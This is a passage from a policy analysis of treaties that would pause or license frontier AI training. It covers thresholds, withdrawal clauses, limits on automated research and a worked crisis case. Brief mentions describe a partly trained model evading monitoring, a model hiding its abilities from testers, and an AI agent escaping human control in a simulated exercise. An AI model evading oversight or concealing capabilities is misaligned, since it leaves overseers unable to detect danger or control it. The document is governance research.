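Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. By their figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the prohibited level. A thousand would need about 12 days. Governments might miss a cluster of that size, so approval rules depend heavily on chip monitoring that finds such clusters before they start work.

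### Expiry and withdrawal

An agreement that bans individual training runs unless they are approved can itself expire if the parties do nothing. Finke would give the parties five years to agree on conditions for relaxing the limits. If they failed, they could agree to extend the agreement by two years or let it end, so a complete deadlock after five years would remove the limits. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, so a deadlock would leave the limits in place.

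Finke favours a fixed term partly because everyone can tell when it has ended, whereas it is much harder to tell when a condition such as adequate progress in AI safety has been met. Past treaties offer good precedents for fixed terms. A fixed term could also serve as a stopgap while researchers worked out better conditions, and governments that expect their view of AI to change may be readier to join if they know when their commitment ends.

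The drawback is that companies expecting the limits to end could spend the final months preparing to train as soon as they did. Lobbyists could also plan their campaigns around the expiry date. In the Iran case, an approaching expiry date pushed governments to act while they still could, but companies and governments that wanted to resume training would have an incentive to wait. A better compromise might be to extend the limits a few months at a time after the fifth year unless the parties voted to end them, although some governments would then be less willing to sign.

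Governments may also want to leave the agreement early. Finke suggests allowing this in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with 12 months in the draft by Scher and colleagues. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members with the same notice period could leave in time to stay ahead.

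This reasoning works less well if the outside country has already automated its research. If its research started at three times the ordinary pace and that pace doubled every three months, it would make about 20 months of ordinary progress during the members' notice period. A government that expected this would probably break the agreement rather than wait. But a shorter notice period would not clearly be better, because it would give the other members less time to respond to an ordinary withdrawal.

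Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Withdrawal clauses have caused trouble in earlier treaties. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many governments still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But without a withdrawal clause, a government that changed its mind might secretly violate the agreement instead of announcing its departure.

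### How a fixed threshold loses force

An approval rule can remain in force while developers achieve more and more below its threshold. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If software progress is k times as fast as that, a run of 10^24 FLOP t years after the states set the limit reaches the same capability as a run of 10^24 × 3^(kt) FLOP on the day they set it. After one year, the equivalent is 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the estimated pace (k = 1) and 27 × 10^24 FLOP at three times that pace (k = 3).

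| Time since states set the limit | Effective size of a 10^24 run at the ordinary pace | At three times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| 1 year | 3 × 10^24 | 27 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 9 × 10^24 | 729 × 10^24 |

After two years at the faster pace, a run just below the ban could achieve what takes more than 7 × 10^26 FLOP today. Runs that need no approval would also become more powerful. At the ordinary pace, a run of 10^22 FLOP could match what 10^24 FLOP can do now in just over four years' time. At three times that pace, this would happen in about 17 months. Small runs may improve more slowly than these figures suggest, since some evidence shows software efficiency growing faster at large scales than at small ones.

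To keep the ban as strict as it was on the first day, states would have to lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after a year of ordinary progress, or to 3.7 × 10^22 after a year at the faster pace. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular reviews by an expert panel and point out that the European Commission can already update the threshold in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. They propose using broad tests of capability to choose the new threshold. If a model matched an earlier one with half the computation, for example, regulators could halve the threshold. But regulators can see the change only after somebody has trained and tested the more efficient model.

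States could apply a default here too: the threshold would fall threefold each year unless they voted to keep it. If they deadlocked, the limit would stay about as strict as it began, provided progress kept its ordinary pace. If progress ran three times as fast, the limit would be nine times too high after a year, compared with 27 times under a fixed threshold.

Lower thresholds eventually become difficult to enforce. Scher and colleagues note that governments would have to monitor smaller chip clusters as the computation needed falls. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

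### Limits on automated research

Faster research makes thresholds become ineffective sooner, so states could limit the research as well. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, demanded this in response to the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call in September. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), wants governments to press companies to limit "the use of recursive self improvement" immediately, until research has made it safe. He credits the idea to Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. He also asks governments to invest more in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China.

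Brakel does not define the limit. Using AI to improve AI includes both an engineer asking a model to correct a line of code and a company whose agents design and run thousands of experiments. A rule could restrict the share of research that AI systems do, but it would face the same measurement problems as a trigger based on that share. It would be easier to require permission before the most capable models use tools in a company's research clusters. OpenAI imposed a similar restriction on itself during its September pause, so such a rule is at least technically possible.

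If a limit kept research at its ordinary pace, 10^24 FLOP would achieve after a year what 3 × 10^24 achieves now, instead of what 27 × 10^24 does. This would close most of the gap, but human researchers would still weaken the threshold every year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict human research into better general training methods, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. They accept that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea.

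Scher and colleagues propose to verify the restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. These methods would work less well against automated research, because inspectors would have to find out what many copies of a model were working on. Scher and colleagues say this is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model, and would require more intrusive controls. They hoped to avoid these controls by stopping development early, and in August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously contribute much to AI research. The companies' own figures for 2026 make that assumption doubtful.

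The draft's list of approved techniques could help without requiring inspectors to watch every experiment. A training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on the list. If an AI system discovered a better training method, the developer could not use it in such a run until the technical body had added it to the list. This would slow the loop at the point where improved software produces a better model. Inspectors could compare the training code with the list without needing to know whether a person or a machine discovered a method.

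Developers could still use new methods in runs below 10^22 FLOP, where the rule does not apply. The list also covers only methods that change a model's parameters, so a company would not need approval to give an existing model better instructions or tools and then use the improved system to find further improvements.

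## The three remedies applied to one case

The remedies are easiest to compare on a single hypothetical case. A developer in country A has a model that does most of the developer's research and has designed a 60-day training run for its successor. On day 0, when the run is due to start, tests show that the current model can break into well-defended computer networks without help. That crosses a capability trigger that countries A and B, the two leading AI states, agreed on years earlier. Country A considers the tests unreliable and wants the run to go ahead. Country B thinks nobody could contain the successor.

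The assumptions are generous at first. Both governments learn of the result on day 0, and the developer obeys any valid order at once. Unless stated otherwise, an order also stops the developer from using its models for research. Research starts at three times its ordinary pace, and that pace doubles every three months (s = 3 and T = 3 in the delay formula). A month has 30 days. The cost of a false alarm includes only idle chips. For 100,000 H100s, that is about $65 million a month at the price Scher and colleagues give.

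### Four arrangements

A consensus council that needs six months would issue its order four months after the run finishes on day 60. Research has made about 7.6 months of ordinary progress by day 60 and 39 months by day 180. By then the finished model may already have designed later runs. Without a feedback loop, research would make only six months of progress before the order, but the council would still be too slow for this run, which would finish on day 60 anyway. There will also be no order at all unless country A changes its mind within the six months.

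An official with emergency powers stops the run on day 1, after about three days' worth of ordinary progress. The order lapses on day 31 because the two governments still disagree, and the run finishes on day 90. Even if the official could renew the order twice, the run would finish on day 150, before a council that takes six months could decide. The thirty-day order would still slow research, which by day 180 would have made about 28 months of ordinary progress instead of 39, assuming it resumed at the pace it had reached before the halt.

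An expert committee gives its advice on day 8, based on the time the WHO committee on COVID-19 took from its first meeting to its agreement that there was an emergency. If the advice persuades country A and the council orders a halt that day, research has by then made as much progress as it ordinarily would in 0.8 months. If the advice only saves the council a month of fact-finding, the order comes on day 150, long after the run has finished. Experts might persuade country A if it doubts the tests, but they can do little if it accepts the danger and fears losing its lead more.

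Under a default-off rule, the disagreement keeps the run from ever starting. But if the rule covers only training, the developer's models can continue their research. Without a stronger model, they might stay at three times the ordinary pace and make 18 months of progress by day 180. If they found other ways to speed themselves up, they could make 39 months of progress by then.

In the table, progress is in months of ordinary progress, counted until an order takes effect or until day 180 if none does.

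| Arrangement | Day the run stops | Progress, s = 3 and T = 3 | Progress at a constant ordinary pace | Result of deadlock | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus council | Finishes on day 60 | 39 | 6 | No order | None before day 180 |
| Official's thirty-day order | Day 1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | Run resumes on day 31 and finishes on day 90 | $65 million |
| Expert advice to the council | Day 8 at the earliest | 0.8 if the council acts at once, 39 if it never does | 0.3 or 6 | Run finishes on day 60 | None if the experts recognise it |
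| Default-off rule for training and research | Never starts | 0 | 0 | Both stay off | $65 million a month |
| Default-off rule for training only | Never starts | 18 to 39 | 6 | Run stays off, research continues | Up to $65 million a month |

False alarms would matter more if they were common. If nine alarms in ten were false, thirty-day orders would waste $585 million in idle chips for each real danger, and six-month deadlocks under a default-off rule would waste about $3.5 billion. Developers would then have a strong reason to lobby for a higher trigger.

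### What simulated crises can and cannot show

The six months in this case is an assumption. Simulations might provide a better figure, but no published exercise appears to report how long an international body took to decide on an AI crisis. The closest exercises test how officials reason under pressure.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that the research organisation RAND Europe developed with British and Canadian partners. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

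Without agreed triggers, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also depended on what the developer chose to tell them, and found international negotiations too slow during the crisis. The government in the scenario had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure and suffering political damage. Country A would be in a similar position if it had backed its developer.

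RAND's American exercises simulate the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The participants' advice depended on who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult. This supports having investigators ready before a crisis, because a government that wrongly blames another country may antagonise a partner it needs.

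Urgency can also turn governments away from joint decisions. In another RAND scenario, a US company claimed to have built artificial general intelligence, and China was trying to do so within a year. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who expected whoever built it first to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The same news could therefore lead one government to seek a halt and another to speed up.

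None of these sessions could have measured a decision delay, because the organisers controlled the clock. Each of RAND's American exercises lasts two hours and has two turns, and RAND ran 52 of them across nine scenarios in about a year, according to Girven. In the Los Angeles scenario, a week passed between the turns whatever the participants decided. Because everyone is in one room, the exercises also leave out the time that diplomats spend waiting for instructions from their capitals.

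Other exercises cover more of the international setting. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants played US agencies and foreign actors, including China, in a scenario where China had developed artificial general intelligence. They struggled to verify intelligence and to agree on a proportionate response. *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a full-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government in 2025.

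Academics have developed the tabletop game Intelligence Rising since 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes it as covering AI research, governance and geopolitics. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that the games support the fear that competition leads to reckless use of unsafe technology. These findings concern the pressure to race and offer little evidence about which voting rule would help.

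An exercise could measure the delay by giving several pairs of delegations the same incident, assigning each pair a different rule, and making the delegations wait for instructions from officials in another room. But players might agree more easily than governments, which have companies and elections to worry about.

### How the remedies could work together

A combined procedure would block training runs by default and ask experts to recommend whether to allow each one. An official could pause an approved run, and a council of both governments would review the recommendations and the pauses. The procedure would also have to cover research done by the most capable models. If country B were willing to accept the experts' advice, the invented case might go as follows.

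| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trigger keeps the run off and suspends the developer's automated research |
| 8 | The experts recommend releasing the run with extra monitoring |
| 15 | Both governments approve it for 30 days |
| 30 | Inspectors find that the partly trained model can evade the monitoring |
| 31 | The official pauses the run for 30 days |
| 45 | The permission expires |
| 61 | The pause lapses, but the run stays off without new approval |

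The expiring permission makes up for the main weakness of the official's power, because the run cannot simply resume when the pause lapses. The official can shorten the time a dangerous run continues under a valid permission. If a danger appeared at a random point in the 30 days and there were no pause, the run would continue for 15 more days on average, enough for about 1.6 months of ordinary progress. A pause the next day would reduce this to 0.1 months.

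The official therefore adds only modest protection when permissions are short. The official would matter more if several developers' approved runs used the same faulty method, since the official could pause them all at once.

If country B rejected the experts' advice on day 15, the run would stay off at a cost of $65 million a month. Country A would then have a reason to offer more inspections or a smaller run, though the three remedies together would not have settled the disagreement. The rules could also require country B to renew its refusal every 30 days, with technical reasons, whenever the experts favoured release. If the alarm was false and country B accepted the advice on day 15, the idle chips would have cost about $33 million.

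The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a related approach, called Plan A, in a scenario where the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries would declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training runs while they negotiated, though existing models could probably keep running.

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they did, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. There would be no global regulator, so no run would have to wait for a council's ruling. In the invented case, however, country A would apply the rules to its own developer, so country B would be protected only if the two countries had already agreed on rules clear enough to stop the run.

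### Where the combination fails

The combination depends on accurate information about the model. If the developer's tests miss the dangerous capability for 60 days while automated research continues, research makes about 7.6 months of ordinary progress before the trigger has any effect. Worse, a run that comes up for approval during those 60 days will look routine, and the experts may recommend release. A default-off rule forces the developer to apply but doesn't ensure that the application is accurate. Independent testers could find some of what the developer missed, though a model that hid its abilities from the developer might also hide them from the testers.

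Country A could also tell its developer to ignore the rule. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long an agreement such as Plan A could hold between two competing countries. In the model, a government that discovers a violation in time restarts its own development if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. Country B would therefore probably respond to a refusal by resuming the race, but country A's developer would already have gained a lead by then.

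The importance of that lead would depend on how quickly its owner could turn it into a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that an agreement between two equally capable countries holds only if a decisive breakout requires a lead at least as long as a "critical window". If a lead of a few weeks were enough, even quick detection could come too late to deter cheating.

A long period with training off could make a collapse of the rules more dangerous. *Additional research for Plan A* reports a criticism by Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the estimates of a software feedback loop, that the plan would accumulate "dry tinder". He means chips that the rules keep out of the most important capabilities research, but that companies could quickly redirect to it if the rules collapsed. At today's growth rate, the world's AI computing capacity would be 1.8 times as large after a six-month deadlock.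 Limiting chip production would reduce this danger but would be worse for everyone who uses AI.

Fear of a common danger may not prevent a refusal. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the United States and China could share that fear and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds and who inspects facilities linked to the military. A government could also accuse the other side of cheating to justify its own departure. Finke recounts an example from the series of nuclear arms treaties that began with START in 1991. The United States and Russia extended a later treaty by five years, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended, alleging American non-compliance.

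A run outside the agreement is another difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, another actor might catch up in a couple of years. A couple of years is far more time than the council needs for any one decision, but members would have to use it to bring other countries into the agreement or restrict those countries' supply of chips.

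Restricting chips is difficult. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite US export controls, smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. If a secret project had a tenth of the median and each chip performed 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 44 days.

Supporters of Plan A reply that about 99% of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project could not keep pace with the open ones. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's own estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity if it began a year before the deal. Such a project would be at a serious disadvantage while legal development continued, but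 it would gain on everyone else if a default-off rule stopped that development.

Research that needs little computation would be hardest to control. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic argued that somebody will probably discover a learning method so efficient that a superhuman system could run on modest hardware. Rules for large data centres would not cover such a system. Another commenter replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computation. If so, a rule that stopped only the large-scale part would reduce the progress made in six months from 39 months' worth to about four. The 90% figure is only a rough guess.

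*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that companies and states obey limits on research. Some would help find covert projects, while others would monitor high-risk organisations or the use of declared chips, or limit the spread of the technology. The paper ranks the methods by informally weighing their benefits against drawbacks such as loss of privacy. The ranking helps in deciding which methods to develop, but does not show that they would catch a small group working with a few dozen chips.

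The critic of AI 2040 would go further and allow only researchers with security clearances to share advanced methods, with Chinese and American officials present in each other's laboratories. One of the scenario's authors replied that such secrecy would probably make it harder for the public to assess the risks. It would also leave the two most powerful governments with the knowledge to break the agreement. If their inspectors saw an extremely efficient method, either government could use it in secret, and the other could not be sure whether it had.
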